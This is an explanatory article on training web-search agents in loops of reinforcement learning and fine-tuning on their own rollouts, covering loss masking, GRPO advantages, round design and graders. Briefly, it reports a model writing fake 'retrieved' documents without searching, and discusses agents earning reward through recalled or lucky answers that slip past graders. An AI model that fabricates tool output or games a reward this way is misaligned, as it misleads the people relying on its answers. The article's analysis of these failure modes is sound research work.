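# Web search agents that train on their own reinforcement-learning rollouts

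## Search agents, rollouts and the two kinds of training

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating between reasoning and calls to a search tool. It writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. A large general-purpose model can do this from a prompt alone. Smaller models tend to do it badly without training, and developers commonly use two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make its own attempts, scores them, and makes higher-scoring attempts more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

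Some developers alternate the two kinds of training in a loop. The RL stage produces thousands of complete attempts, or rollouts. A filter keeps the good ones, the developers fine-tune a model on them, and the next RL stage starts from that fine-tuned model. One pass through the loop is called a round. In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) described what they believed to be the first such loop for web search. The loop is appealing because nobody has to write example rollouts by hand. It is harder to tell whether later rounds achieve anything that plain RL would not have.

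### A rollout on a two-hop question

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) developed the format that later search agents adopted. The model writes a thought, which is free-text reasoning, and then an action, such as a search call. The tool returns an observation, and the cycle repeats. A thought has no effect outside the rollout and only adds to the text that the model sees when it picks its next action.

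*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes its agent's rollout for the question of who was US president in the year Citibank was founded. This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires combining facts from two or more sources. In its first thought, the agent plans to find the year and then the president. It searches for Citibank's founding year. In its next thought, it picks 1812 out of the results, and then it searches for the president of the United States in 1812. It finds the name James Madison in the second batch of results and ends the rollout by writing that name between two answer tags.

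When the model writes the tag that closes a query, a program halts generation, runs the search, inserts the results into the text between their own tags, and lets the model continue. In EvolveSearch, a search typically returns a list of ten titles and snippets, and the agent may search up to ten times. Formally, the model is a policy that assigns a probability $\pi(\tau_t,\alpha_t\mid\mathcal{H}_t)$ to each possible next thought $\tau_t$ and action $\alpha_t$, given the history $\mathcal{H}_t$ of thoughts, actions and observations so far. Training changes these probabilities but not the search tool.

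The ReAct format alone does not make a model good at searching. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, with questions from the multi-hop set HotpotQA. It got 27.4% exactly right in the ReAct format and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory without tools. They then read 200 of the outputs. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of the failures with it. Of the failures with search, 23% came from useless search results and 47% from faulty reasoning, including frequent loops in which the model repeated an earlier thought and action.

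### Fine-tuning on a rollout, and why the search results drop out

Suppose somebody has a good rollout and wants to fine-tune a model on it. At each position in the text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and training pushes it down. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$L=-\frac{1}{\sum_{i}\mathbb{I}[y_i\neq o]}\sum_{i}\mathbb{I}[y_i\neq o]\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

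where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ is the $i$-th piece of the rollout, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The indicator $\mathbb{I}[y_i\neq o]$ equals 1 for text that the model wrote and 0 for text that came from the search tool. That indicator is the mask. The search results stay in the context, so the model still reads "1812" before it writes its second query, but they contribute nothing to the loss.

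Without the mask, the model would be trained to write search results, and it could learn to guess what a web page contains instead of looking. During RL, Song and colleagues' model sometimes wrote a block of "retrieved" documents itself without having issued a query, and they had to penalise this. Retrieved text could also make up most of the loss. The model wrote about 120 words in the Citibank rollout. If each search returned three passages of 100 words, the tool would contribute 600 words, and five sixths of an unmasked loss would come from text that the model never has to produce.

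The same issue arises in RL, where *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of the mask. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask and measured exact-match accuracy on seven question sets. The average was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without, and the model trained with the mask scored higher on all seven. *R-Search* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, because they add noise to the gradient, but keeps the loss on the evidence summaries its model writes from them, since those are the model's own words. Earlier, Yao and colleagues (2022) used no mask when they fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 correct rollouts, and trained them to reproduce the full text, including the observations.

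### Outcome rewards and GRPO

RL needs a numerical reward for each rollout. An outcome reward depends on the final result, regardless of how sensible the steps were. Jin and colleagues use the simplest version, which is 1 if the answer string matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. EvolveSearch scores a rollout 0 if it breaks the prescribed format, 0.5 if the format is right but the answer is wrong, and 1.0 if both are right.

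Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, turns such scores into a training signal by comparing rollouts with one another. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and takes the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of rollout $i$ with reward $R_i$ is

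$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and every token that the model wrote in that rollout gets the same value, the brilliant query and the pointless one alike.

EvolveSearch samples 16 rollouts per question. Say 4 of them are correct and earn 1.0, while 12 are wrong but well formatted and earn 0.5. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.217. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1.0 − 0.625) / 0.217, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the 4 more likely and those of the 12 less likely. (The EvolveSearch paper describes the mean and standard deviation as running over the batch; this example follows the original definition, over the rollouts for one question.)

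The half credit for format has no effect here. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give exactly the same advantages, because the formula removes both the level and the scale of the scores. The half credit matters once a rollout breaks the format. If one of the 12 wrong rollouts were malformed and received a reward of 0, its advantage would be −2.25, while the other 11 wrong ones would rise to −0.36 and the correct ones would fall to +1.54.

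If all 16 rollouts succeed or all 16 fail, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This problem gets worse as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an RL system for mathematics from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the number of questions the model answered correctly in every rollout kept rising during training, so fewer questions in each batch contributed to learning. The system therefore keeps sampling until the batch holds only questions with mixed results.

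When a share $p$ of the group is correct and the rest are wrong in the same way, dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct rollout an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That is +1 when half the group succeeds and +3.87 when a single rollout out of 16 does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favours questions on which the rollouts mostly agree, and that a 2025 proposal would drop it for that reason. Dropping it would put less weight on hard questions with rare successes, which are arguably the ones the model can learn the most from.

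The full objective adds two brakes. In the form that Zhang and colleagues use, training maximises

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. The clip removes any benefit from pushing that ratio too far in one update. With $\epsilon=0.2$, if a token in a good rollout had probability 0.01, raising it past 0.012 adds nothing to the objective. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises drift from a fixed reference model. Jin and colleagues also apply the mask to this term, so search results count in neither term.

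### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

*DeepSeekMath* writes both kinds of training as the same update, which moves the weights in the direction that raises each token's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT, while in GRPO it is essentially the advantage, which can be negative.

Rejection sampling fine-tuning falls between these two kinds of training. It is SFT on those of a model's own outputs that pass a check, so the coefficient is 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for the rest. Given the 16 rollouts above, it would train the model on only the 4 correct ones, whereas GRPO would also push the model away from the other 12. However, it can use saved rollouts in later rounds of training, which ordinary GRPO does not allow.

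The age of the rollouts matters. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on outputs sampled once from the starting model with fine-tuning on outputs sampled continually from the model as it changed. The two methods performed about equally early on, but continual sampling later did clearly better. The experiment used a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, so it applies to search only by analogy, but it gives a reason to collect new rollouts each round.

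### The problem the loop answers

Good example rollouts for SFT are scarce. Writing out thoughts and queries by hand is slow, and collecting rollouts by machine means running many searches in a messy environment. Rollouts from an agent that has not yet learned to search well may not help much. Song and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 4,768 selected rollouts from an ordinary instruction-following model and trained another with RL. Averaged over three question sets, the reference answer appeared in the output 50.1% of the time after SFT and 60.6% after RL. One question asked when the last king of Britain's House of Hanover died. The SFT model wrongly recalled that this was George III and searched only for his date of death. The RL model searched for the king's identity first and got William IV.

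Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL for search often converges in fewer than 100 steps, so much of a large question set adds little. They cite *R1-Searcher* and Jin and colleagues' *Search-R1*, but *Search-R1* fits the claim poorly. In the 7-billion-parameter run whose progress it describes in detail, the reward rose only slightly over the first 100 steps, as the model came to use fewer filler words, and climbed substantially afterwards. The paper used PPO by default, though, and the reward did collapse after many steps in its GRPO runs. Early convergence seems to be a problem in some set-ups but not all.

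In the loop, RL produces rollouts, and SFT on them is meant to give RL a better starting point. The rollouts come from the model's own training runs, so the only outside inputs are questions, reference answers, search results and the grader's verdicts. The SFT option of *MaskSearch* (2025) instead trains a smaller model to imitate rollouts written by a more advanced system. The loop also differs from an agent rewriting its query after poor results while answering. That may improve the one answer, but the agent's weights stay the same, so it gets no better at later questions.

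### From self-training to search agents

The recipe is older than search agents. Gulcehre and colleagues named it Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) in 2023. ReST samples outputs from the model, scores them, fine-tunes the model on the good ones, and repeats. Sampling is called the Grow step and fine-tuning the Improve step, and *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) explains that one Grow step can feed several Improve steps. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the method and explained that ReST collects data with a model frozen since the previous iteration, whereas standard RL uses the latest version of the model, which changes constantly.

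*ReST meets ReAct* applied the recipe to a search agent the same year. For language agents more broadly, *Re-ReST* (2024) added a reflector that helps obtain better training samples, though the method needs ground-truth feedback during training. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) addressed the problem of lucky guesses that earn full reward and then become training examples. It first looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards, then picks the best rollout that follows such a sequence. EvolveSearch replaced the frozen model used for sampling with a full RL stage, so the agent improves while it generates the rollouts that will later train it.

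### The question sets

Results for these agents come mostly from a handful of public benchmarks:

- HotpotQA: questions that require reasoning over two or more Wikipedia passages. Some of its reference answers have gone out of date.
- 2WikiMultihopQA: multi-hop questions built from Wikipedia and the Wikidata database. They are rather alike, and Song and colleagues found that training on this set alone gave much worse results than training on HotpotQA alone.
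- MuSiQue: questions of two to four hops, composed by chaining single-hop questions together. Scores here are usually the lowest of the four Wikipedia-style sets.
- Bamboogle: a small set of 125 hand-written two-hop questions, including the ones about Citibank and the House of Hanover.
- BrowseComp: an OpenAI set of questions with short answers that are very hard to find on the web. Human searchers solved fewer than a third.
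- GAIA: tasks for a general assistant, many of which mix web browsing with reading files or doing calculations.

*EvolveSearch* and *Search-R1* also test on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. *EvolveSearch* counts these among its seven "multi-hop" benchmarks, but *Search-R1* classes them as general question answering. A single good search is often enough to answer their questions.

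## Arranging a round: starting model, questions and order of stages

Anyone building such a loop has to choose which model each round starts from, which questions it uses, which rollouts it keeps and when it ends. The EvolveSearch loop is a good worked example because Zhang and colleagues published it as a short algorithm with most of its settings.

### The EvolveSearch procedure

The loop draws on 80,000 questions with reference answers: 10,000 each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 30,000 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The base model, meaning the model as it stood before any training in the loop, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The steps are:

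1. Split the questions evenly into ten parts of 8,000 and create an empty pool for rollouts.
2. Filter the pool down to 2,000 correct rollouts, at most one per question, preferring those with the most searches. Fine-tune the base model on them.
3. Run RL on the next 8,000 questions, starting from the fine-tuned model and making 16 rollouts per question.
4. Add the new rollouts to the pool.
5. Go back to step 2 with the original base model, not the RL model.

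The final product is the RL model from the last round. The two stages have these settings:

| Setting | SFT stage | RL stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | the model from the SFT stage |
| Data per round | 2,000 rollouts | 8,000 questions, 16 rollouts each |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| Searches per rollout | – | at most 10 |

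The SFT stage is very short, with 2,000 rollouts at 64 per update giving about 31 updates. If the RL batch size counts questions, each RL stage has about 62 updates. That is fewer than 100, the number of steps within which Zhang and colleagues say RL for search often converges. They split the data for ten rounds but report three, so the published results use 24,000 of the 80,000 questions.

### The first round has an empty pool

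In the first round, step 2 has no data to fine-tune on. The algorithm in the paper's appendix starts with an empty pool and immediately calls for fine-tuning on it, so the first RL stage must in effect start from plain Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues don't comment on this, but their results are consistent with it. After one round, EvolveSearch's average scores are within 0.3 points of those of the RL-only control, which used the same questions and RL settings but no SFT on its own rollouts. Two runs of the same procedure could easily differ by that much.

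EvolveSearch skipped the cold start, an SFT stage that prepares a model for RL. Evidence from other search agents is mixed on whether this is a good idea. *InfoAgent* (2025), which targets difficult searches like those in BrowseComp, found that when RL was applied directly to an ordinary instruction-following model, its reward barely rose and it made fewer tool calls. After SFT, the model learned to try different queries and repeated itself less as RL went on. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found that RL reached about the same final accuracy with or without a cold start. However, RL straight from the base model occasionally collapsed, and the model then wrote garbled tool calls that could not be run, which never happened after a cold start.

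Question difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. RL needs some successes to reinforce, and a weak starting model may produce very few on hard questions. EvolveSearch's agent needs only about three searches for most of its test questions, so a better starting model may matter less there than on BrowseComp.

### GLM-4.5's version of the loop

*GLM-4.5* (2025) is the technical report on a 355-billion-parameter model from the company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Its developers used a similar loop, which they call iterative distillation, for agents that search the web and write code:

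1. Run RL on a cold-start model until it reaches a certain number of steps or stops improving.
2. Replace the original cold-start data with responses from the RL-trained model.
3. Fine-tune on the new data to get a better cold-start model.
4. Resume RL from that model, raising the difficulty of the tasks as training proceeds.

An automated pipeline built some of the multi-hop search questions from knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). Others were made with human help, by extracting facts from several web pages and obscuring some of the details. The reward for a search rollout is the accuracy of its final answer. If the agent writes a tool call in the wrong format, the rollout stops and its reward is zero. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without the division by the standard deviation that EvolveSearch uses.

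The developers say they use the loop because RL on agent tasks takes a long time. It isn't obvious why fine-tuning should save time, since the RL-trained model could simply keep training. Perhaps the fine-tuned model explores more widely or learns faster in the next stage, but *GLM-4.5* gives no measurements of this. Its description of the step also omits the number of rounds, whether the responses were filtered, and any comparison with a run that just continued RL. The developers did run controlled comparisons of other choices, such as the order of mathematics problems, on a smaller model. The GLM-4.5 model scored 26.4% on BrowseComp, but this is weak evidence for the loop because the score also reflects the model's pre-training, its other RL stages and a later merger of several expert models.

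Developers also alternate RL and SFT outside search. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes how Tencent did this for a model that reasons about robots and physical spaces. Tencent ran the cycle once and judged that sufficient.

### Restart from the base model or continue?

EvolveSearch restarts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every round, so what the model learned from RL in the first round can carry over to the second only through 2,000 texts and about 31 updates. That looks wasteful, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the choice.

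*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that operates desktop software and, following earlier work on such agents, restarted each SFT round from the same checkpoint to avoid "potential optimization drift". Tencent restarted from its pre-trained model because, according to *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, further fine-tuning of the RL model would carry over its narrow range of behaviour at the end of RL. Tencent fine-tuned the pre-trained model on about a million reasoning examples, mixed with questions that call for a direct answer, so that it would learn both ways of responding together. A million examples can carry much more of what RL achieved into the restarted model than 2,000 can.

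Restarting also makes a loop easier to correct. If a round turns out to have produced bad rollouts, the builder can delete them from the pool and fine-tune again. After several rounds of continued training, the builder has no comparable way to remove one round's influence from the weights.

Continuing from the last checkpoint keeps everything the model learned during RL, including what it learned from failed rollouts, which SFT on successful ones cannot pass on directly. Continuing can also require less training. Yu and colleagues collected 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks for their three SFT rounds and trained on all the tasks collected so far in each round, for a total of about 279,000 examples. If each round had continued from the last and used only the new data, the total would have been 115,000. This saving would be trivial in EvolveSearch.

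The main risk of continuing is that a model loses skills it had earlier. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on GLM-4.5's successor, warns that training for one objective after another can gradually erode earlier abilities. The developers added a final stage to repair this. The model writes a response, and a checkpoint saved from an earlier stage acts as its teacher. Each token's advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{t}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

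which is positive where the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the model does. One response per prompt is enough, because the comparison is with the teacher rather than with other rollouts.

This distillation restores old skills at the end of training, whereas GLM-4.5's iterative distillation prepares a model for more RL. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists a related change in DeepSeek-V4, whose developers now merge expert models by distilling from several teachers instead of using an RL stage. Some large developers have thus switched to training a model to match a teacher's probabilities when they combine or repair models. Tencent's 2026 model, by contrast, still went through SFT on saved texts between its RL stages.

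The warning in *GLM-5* applies only partly to a search loop, because GLM-5's stages pursued different objectives, while every RL stage in EvolveSearch trains the same skill. An agent whose training continues from the latest RL model might lose general abilities that nobody tests, but it is less likely to forget how to search. The direct test would be to fine-tune the base model and the latest RL model separately on the same 2,000 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. On present evidence, restarting from the base model is the more cautious choice, but nobody has shown that it gives a better search agent.

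### Keep the RL rollouts or sample new ones?

The rollouts in EvolveSearch's pool are by-products of RL, so they take no extra compute to produce and already have grades. They also come from many versions of the model, which may make them more varied.

The age of these rollouts is a drawback. EvolveSearch goes through each part of the data once, so all 16 rollouts for a question come from the same point in training. For questions in the first of about 62 batches, the pool gets only rollouts from a model that has had no RL in that round. The model might answer those questions more efficiently by the end of the round, but the loop doesn't sample new answers to them. The experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, where fine-tuning on fresher samples did better in the long run, suggests that this could matter.

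Tencent instead sampled four new responses to each question from the finished RL model and filtered them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* gives two reasons for not using the RL rollouts directly: they mix sound reasoning with spurious reasoning that happened to succeed, and they reflect a narrow distribution from the end of RL. The first reason supports stricter filtering, which a builder could also apply to RL rollouts. The second is odd, because responses sampled from the finished RL model also come from an end-of-RL distribution. The new data was probably broader because Tencent drew the questions from the large, balanced set it had prepared for SFT.

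A search agent has to run new searches whenever it samples new rollouts. Sampling four more for each of EvolveSearch's 8,000 questions would add 32,000 rollouts to the 128,000 already generated during RL, an increase of 25%. A builder could limit the increase by resampling only the questions from the early batches, whose rollouts are the most out of date.

### Fresh questions or the same ones?

EvolveSearch never repeats a question, which makes sense in a loop with SFT. Each saved rollout ends with the answer, so a model fine-tuned on it might recall the answer instead of searching for it. If the next RL stage reused the question, a recalled answer would earn the same reward as one found by searching.

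However, fresh questions run out: EvolveSearch has enough for ten rounds at 8,000 per round. The questions also don't get harder as the model improves, because each of the ten parts is an even share of the same data. Zhang and colleagues observed that most test questions took only three searches and saw this as a sign that their training data were not challenging enough.

Easy questions also limit what a model can learn from its rollouts. *InfoAgent* found that SFT on rollouts with fewer than ten tool calls left models searching too little on complex tasks. EvolveSearch allows at most ten searches, so nearly all the rollouts in its pool would count as short by that standard. Someone building an agent for BrowseComp would need longer rollouts from the start, whatever the loop does afterwards.

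The obvious response is to raise the difficulty, as GLM-4.5's developers did. The best evidence for this in *GLM-4.5* comes from a mathematics experiment with a smaller model. One run stayed on moderately difficult problems and plateaued. Another switched to problems that the model had failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512, and it kept improving.

Copying this in search would be expensive. Finding such questions could take hundreds of rollouts per question, each with its own live web searches, which mathematics doesn't need. The questions would also provide little training signal at first. If an agent succeeds on a question 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, all 16 rollouts fail and provide no training signal. It might be more practical to make questions somewhat harder each round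 and drop those that the model always answers correctly.

Yu and colleagues also collected new tasks every round, but chose them based on where the current model failed. This targets the data better than an even split does, but it complicates measurement. The training set now depends on the model, so a control run would have to use the same tasks to be comparable.

### Add to the pool or replace it?

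The three systems handled old data differently. GLM-4.5's developers replaced the original cold-start data with the RL model's responses. Yu and colleagues trained on all the old and new data. EvolveSearch also kept all the data but trained on only 2,000 rollouts, chosen from both old and new.

In EvolveSearch the new rollouts have an advantage in this competition. The filter prefers rollouts with many searches, and the average number of searches rises from round to round. Old rollouts therefore drop out of the training set gradually, although they stay in the pool. (This holds if the filter looks at the whole pool, as in the paper's algorithm. The overview diagram places the filter before the pool, which could leave more old rollouts in the training set.)

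Keeping old data matters most when each round restarts from the base model, because earlier rounds then influence the new model only through the data. If new data replace the old, one poor RL stage can spoil the next round's starting model. If training instead continues from the last checkpoint, the weights already retain much of what the model learned from the old rollouts, so there is less need to train on them again.

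Replacing old examples suits a loop whose first examples came from another source. The RL model may since have learned a better way of searching than those examples show, in which case its own successful responses should be better training data. A builder could also replace an old rollout only when a new one for the same question scores higher. This is safer than replacing everything, but it requires repeating questions, so it can't be combined with EvolveSearch's use of fresh questions.

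More SFT data doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues varied the SFT set from 4,000 to 16,000 rollouts, without favoring those with many searches, average scores after RL changed by less than a point and in no consistent direction.

### When to end an RL stage

EvolveSearch ends each RL stage after 8,000 questions. This limit is easy to plan for and gives every round and the RL-only control the same amount of data, but it can cut a stage off too early. Stopping Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter *Search-R1* run after 62 steps would have lost most of its gain. That run used PPO, though, so its step counts don't carry over directly.

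Training until scores plateau, as *GLM-4.5* allows, gets more improvement from each stage. Because scores fluctuate, the builder has to decide in advance how small a gain counts as a plateau and over how many steps, and should measure the gain on questions outside the training set.

A plateau may also be a bad time to collect rollouts. As RL proceeds, a model tends to concentrate its probability on fewer next words (its policy entropy falls), so its attempts at a question become more alike. In their RL for reasoning, GLM-4.5's developers countered this by raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random, once the average reward stabilised. They chose the highest temperature that reduced performance on a held-out set by no more than 1%. The same adjustment might help a search loop that runs to a plateau and wants varied rollouts for SFT, though a random query wastes a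 search, a drawback that random words in a proof attempt don't have.

Yu and colleagues chose a third order, running SFT rounds until the gains began to level off and then using RL once at the end. The RL stage added roughly 15 points on each of two difficult computer-use benchmarks, which suggests that RL can still improve an agent after the gains from SFT have slowed. They never used the RL rollouts for more SFT, so they didn't test whether that would have added more.

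### What a round costs

One EvolveSearch round produces 8,000 × 16 = 128,000 rollouts. The three reported rounds produced 384,000, and all ten would produce 1.28 million. Each rollout can contain up to ten searches, so a round could need up to 1.28 million search calls. At three searches per rollout, which is typical on the test questions, it would need about 384,000. The number of queries may exceed the number of calls, because the tool accepts a list of queries in a single call.

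Grading also takes compute. EvolveSearch uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of the agent, to grade each correctly formatted answer. This requires up to 128,000 calls per round, but each call includes only fixed instructions, the question and two short answers, not the whole rollout.

Time can be as much of a problem as computation. Some rollouts finish after one search while others take many, and in a simple set-up the processors sit idle until the slowest rollout is done. For agent tasks, GLM-4.5's developers split their processors into two groups. One generates rollouts continuously, while the other updates the model and periodically sends over the new weights. This avoids the waiting, but some rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model.

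Zhang and colleagues name the extra computation for collecting and filtering rollouts as a limitation but give no figures for it. They suggest filtering rollouts as they arrive. The extra computation should be small next to RL, because the RL-only control has to generate the same 128,000 rollouts anyway. The loop adds storage, a filter that mostly sorts by reward and number of searches, and about 31 SFT updates. The extra computation would become substantial if the builder also sampled new rollouts after each RL stage or fine-tuned on the entire pool every round.

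## Grading rollouts: reference answers, judge models and checked environments

A grader's mistakes do more harm in this loop than in ordinary RL. When the grader passes a bad rollout during RL, training makes that rollout somewhat more likely. In the loop, the rollout can also enter the pool, where the next round's starting model learns to imitate it. Failing a good rollout does less lasting damage because, although RL pushes the model away from it, nothing bad enters the pool.

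The harm from false passes also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. About 3% of the rollouts that pass are wrong if the agent is right 60% of the time, but nearly half are wrong if it is right 5% of the time. A builder who makes the questions harder each round therefore needs a stricter grader. GRPO makes the problem worse, because a wrong answer that is the only one of 16 rollouts to pass gets an advantage of +3.87.

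### Matching strings

The cheapest graders compare the agent's answer with the reference answer as text. Exact match requires the same string, usually after a program has removed capitals and punctuation. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

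For the question about the president in the year Citibank was founded, the reference answer is "James Madison". Four possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Exact match | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Madison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It was James Madison | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| James Madison or James Monroe | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| James Monroe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An F1 reward gives an agent a higher score for answering with only the correct name than for surrounding it with other words. Zhang and colleagues concluded from DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent trained with an F1 reward, that such rewards shorten answers and thereby lower their quality. When they used a judge model for the reward instead, the agent's average rose from 69.5% to 73.2% on the four question sets it had trained on, but fell from 51.6% to 50.3% on three unfamiliar sets. The scores for the F1 version came from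 an earlier paper, and Zhang and colleagues give no answer lengths. The way F1 is calculated makes the shortening plausible, but the harm to quality is less certain.

The EvolveSearch paper also tests its method with three answer rewards: a judge model, recall and F1. The recall reward was 1 if every word of the reference appeared in the answer and 0 otherwise, because all-or-nothing scoring had worked better in preliminary experiments. From the first round to the third, the average score on familiar question sets rose by 2.0 points with the judge model, 1.1 with recall and 0.5 with F1. On unfamiliar sets, the gains were 2.2, 3.0 and 0.7. Each version is scored with its own training metric, so score levels aren't comparable across versions, but F1 gave the smallest gains on both familiar and unfamiliar sets.

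Partial credit may be one reason. EvolveSearch keeps rollouts with a total reward of at least 0.7, and half of the reward is for format. Under F1, a well-formatted rollout that ends in "James Monroe" would earn 0.75. That wrong answer could become a training example unless the threshold was higher in the F1 runs.

### A judge model with a reference answer

A judge model reads the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. EvolveSearch combines its verdict with a format check:

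$$R=\begin{cases}0.5\,(R_f+R_a) & \text{if the format is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_f$ is 1 if the format is correct, and $R_a$ is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The formula gives the scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in the earlier GRPO example. The format is correct only if thoughts, tool calls, tool results and the answer each sit between the prescribed tags.

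The judge's instructions avoid some of the problems with string matching. An answer passes if it contains all the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it, regardless of wording or order. "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" passes as the names of Barack Obama's children, but a long list of candidate names does not. Numbers have to match closely. For the length of one bridge in metres, 3,518 passes and 3,520 fails. The judge is also told to focus on whether the answer matches the reference, not on whether the reference is true.

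This judge has no access to the search that led to the answer. The sample rollout in the EvolveSearch paper shows why that matters. The agent has to say what "the name changed to" after engineers modified the Allison J71 engine to a certain thrust. After three searches, it answers that the name "likely relates to" a version of the F-89 Scorpion fighter that used a different engine, the J35. Zhang and colleagues present the rollout as a success but don't give the reference answer. Even if the name matches the reference, the reasoning is a poor example to imitate.

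*LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a judge with five grades, from 0 for an incorrect answer to 1 for a fully correct one, in steps of 0.25. Finer grades give more groups of rollouts unequal rewards, so GRPO can learn from more questions. The reward also includes a capped bonus for search effort, multiplied by the accuracy reward so that an agent gets no bonus for extra searches if its answer is wrong. A "minimally correct" answer still earns some of the bonus, which makes the boundary between 0 and 0.25 important.

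Evidence that judge models agree with people often concerns average scores. *ReST Meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic and human scores for a varied set of agents and found a correlation of 0.98. That is good enough for choosing between agents, but training needs correct verdicts on individual rollouts, and a judge can rank agents well while accepting the same kind of wrong answer from all of them. Judges also differ in strictness. DeepSeek-V3 scored the third-round EvolveSearch model almost nine points lower on familiar question sets than the training judge did.

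### Ranking steps without reference answers

Reference answers work best for questions with short factual answers. Aksitov and colleagues wanted an agent that writes paragraph-length answers with links to its sources, so they graded without references. They used 500 questions from HotpotQA and 1,500 from Reddit forums where people ask for explanations, including forums on history and science. They ignored the reference answers that HotpotQA supplies.

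Their method grades single steps, such as a search query or a summary of search results:

1. At each step, the agent, a version of Google's PaLM 2-L, writes four candidates.
2. The rollout continues with the candidate that has the lowest perplexity, which is the one the model considers most probable.
3. Afterwards, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L reads the step's input and the candidates, and ranks them according to written guidance.
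4. The top-ranked candidate becomes the training example for that step.

This allows training on questions with no single right answer. It can also use good steps from rollouts that ended badly, which a filter on final answers would discard.

However, the ranking is only relative and has no threshold for rejecting a step, so the best of four bad queries still comes first. The top-ranked query may also differ from the one the agent ran, and then nobody knows what it would have returned. Because the ranker and the agent are versions of the same model, they may accept the same false statements. As a partial safeguard, the agent checks its draft for relevance and for support in the search results. These checks raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1 point for most of the models tested.

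### Checking progress in a closed environment

In *DeepSearch-World*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) built an environment in which a program can check the agent's progress during a rollout as well as its final answer. They generated the environment's 420,000 multi-hop questions by random walks along the links between Wikipedia articles. Each walk gives a chain of entities that the agent has to find, and the question describes these entities without naming them.

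The agent searches an offline copy of about 10 million Wikipedia entries, including the page of every required entity. It has two fixed tools, which always return the same result for the same call. The search tool ranks documents with BM25, a standard formula based on the words they share with the query, and returns snippets and addresses. The visit tool returns the full text of a page.

The environment keeps a list of the required entities and marks each one as found when a tool result first matches it. When a call fails, the environment returns a hint. Early hints give a general suggestion to revise the query, and later ones name a specific entity. In one example, a search for "Baroque crater coordinates" found nothing. After a hint, the agent searched for "Rembrandt named place coordinates" and recovered.

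These checks can expose an agent that immediately guesses the final answer, because most of the listed entities will still be missing. They can't show that the agent understood or used what it found. They may also miss progress when an agent takes a legitimate route that avoids some of the listed entities. At least three of five experts verified each of the 377 validation questions, but some of the 420,000 training questions may be ambiguous, because a description that hides an entity's name can fit more than one entity.

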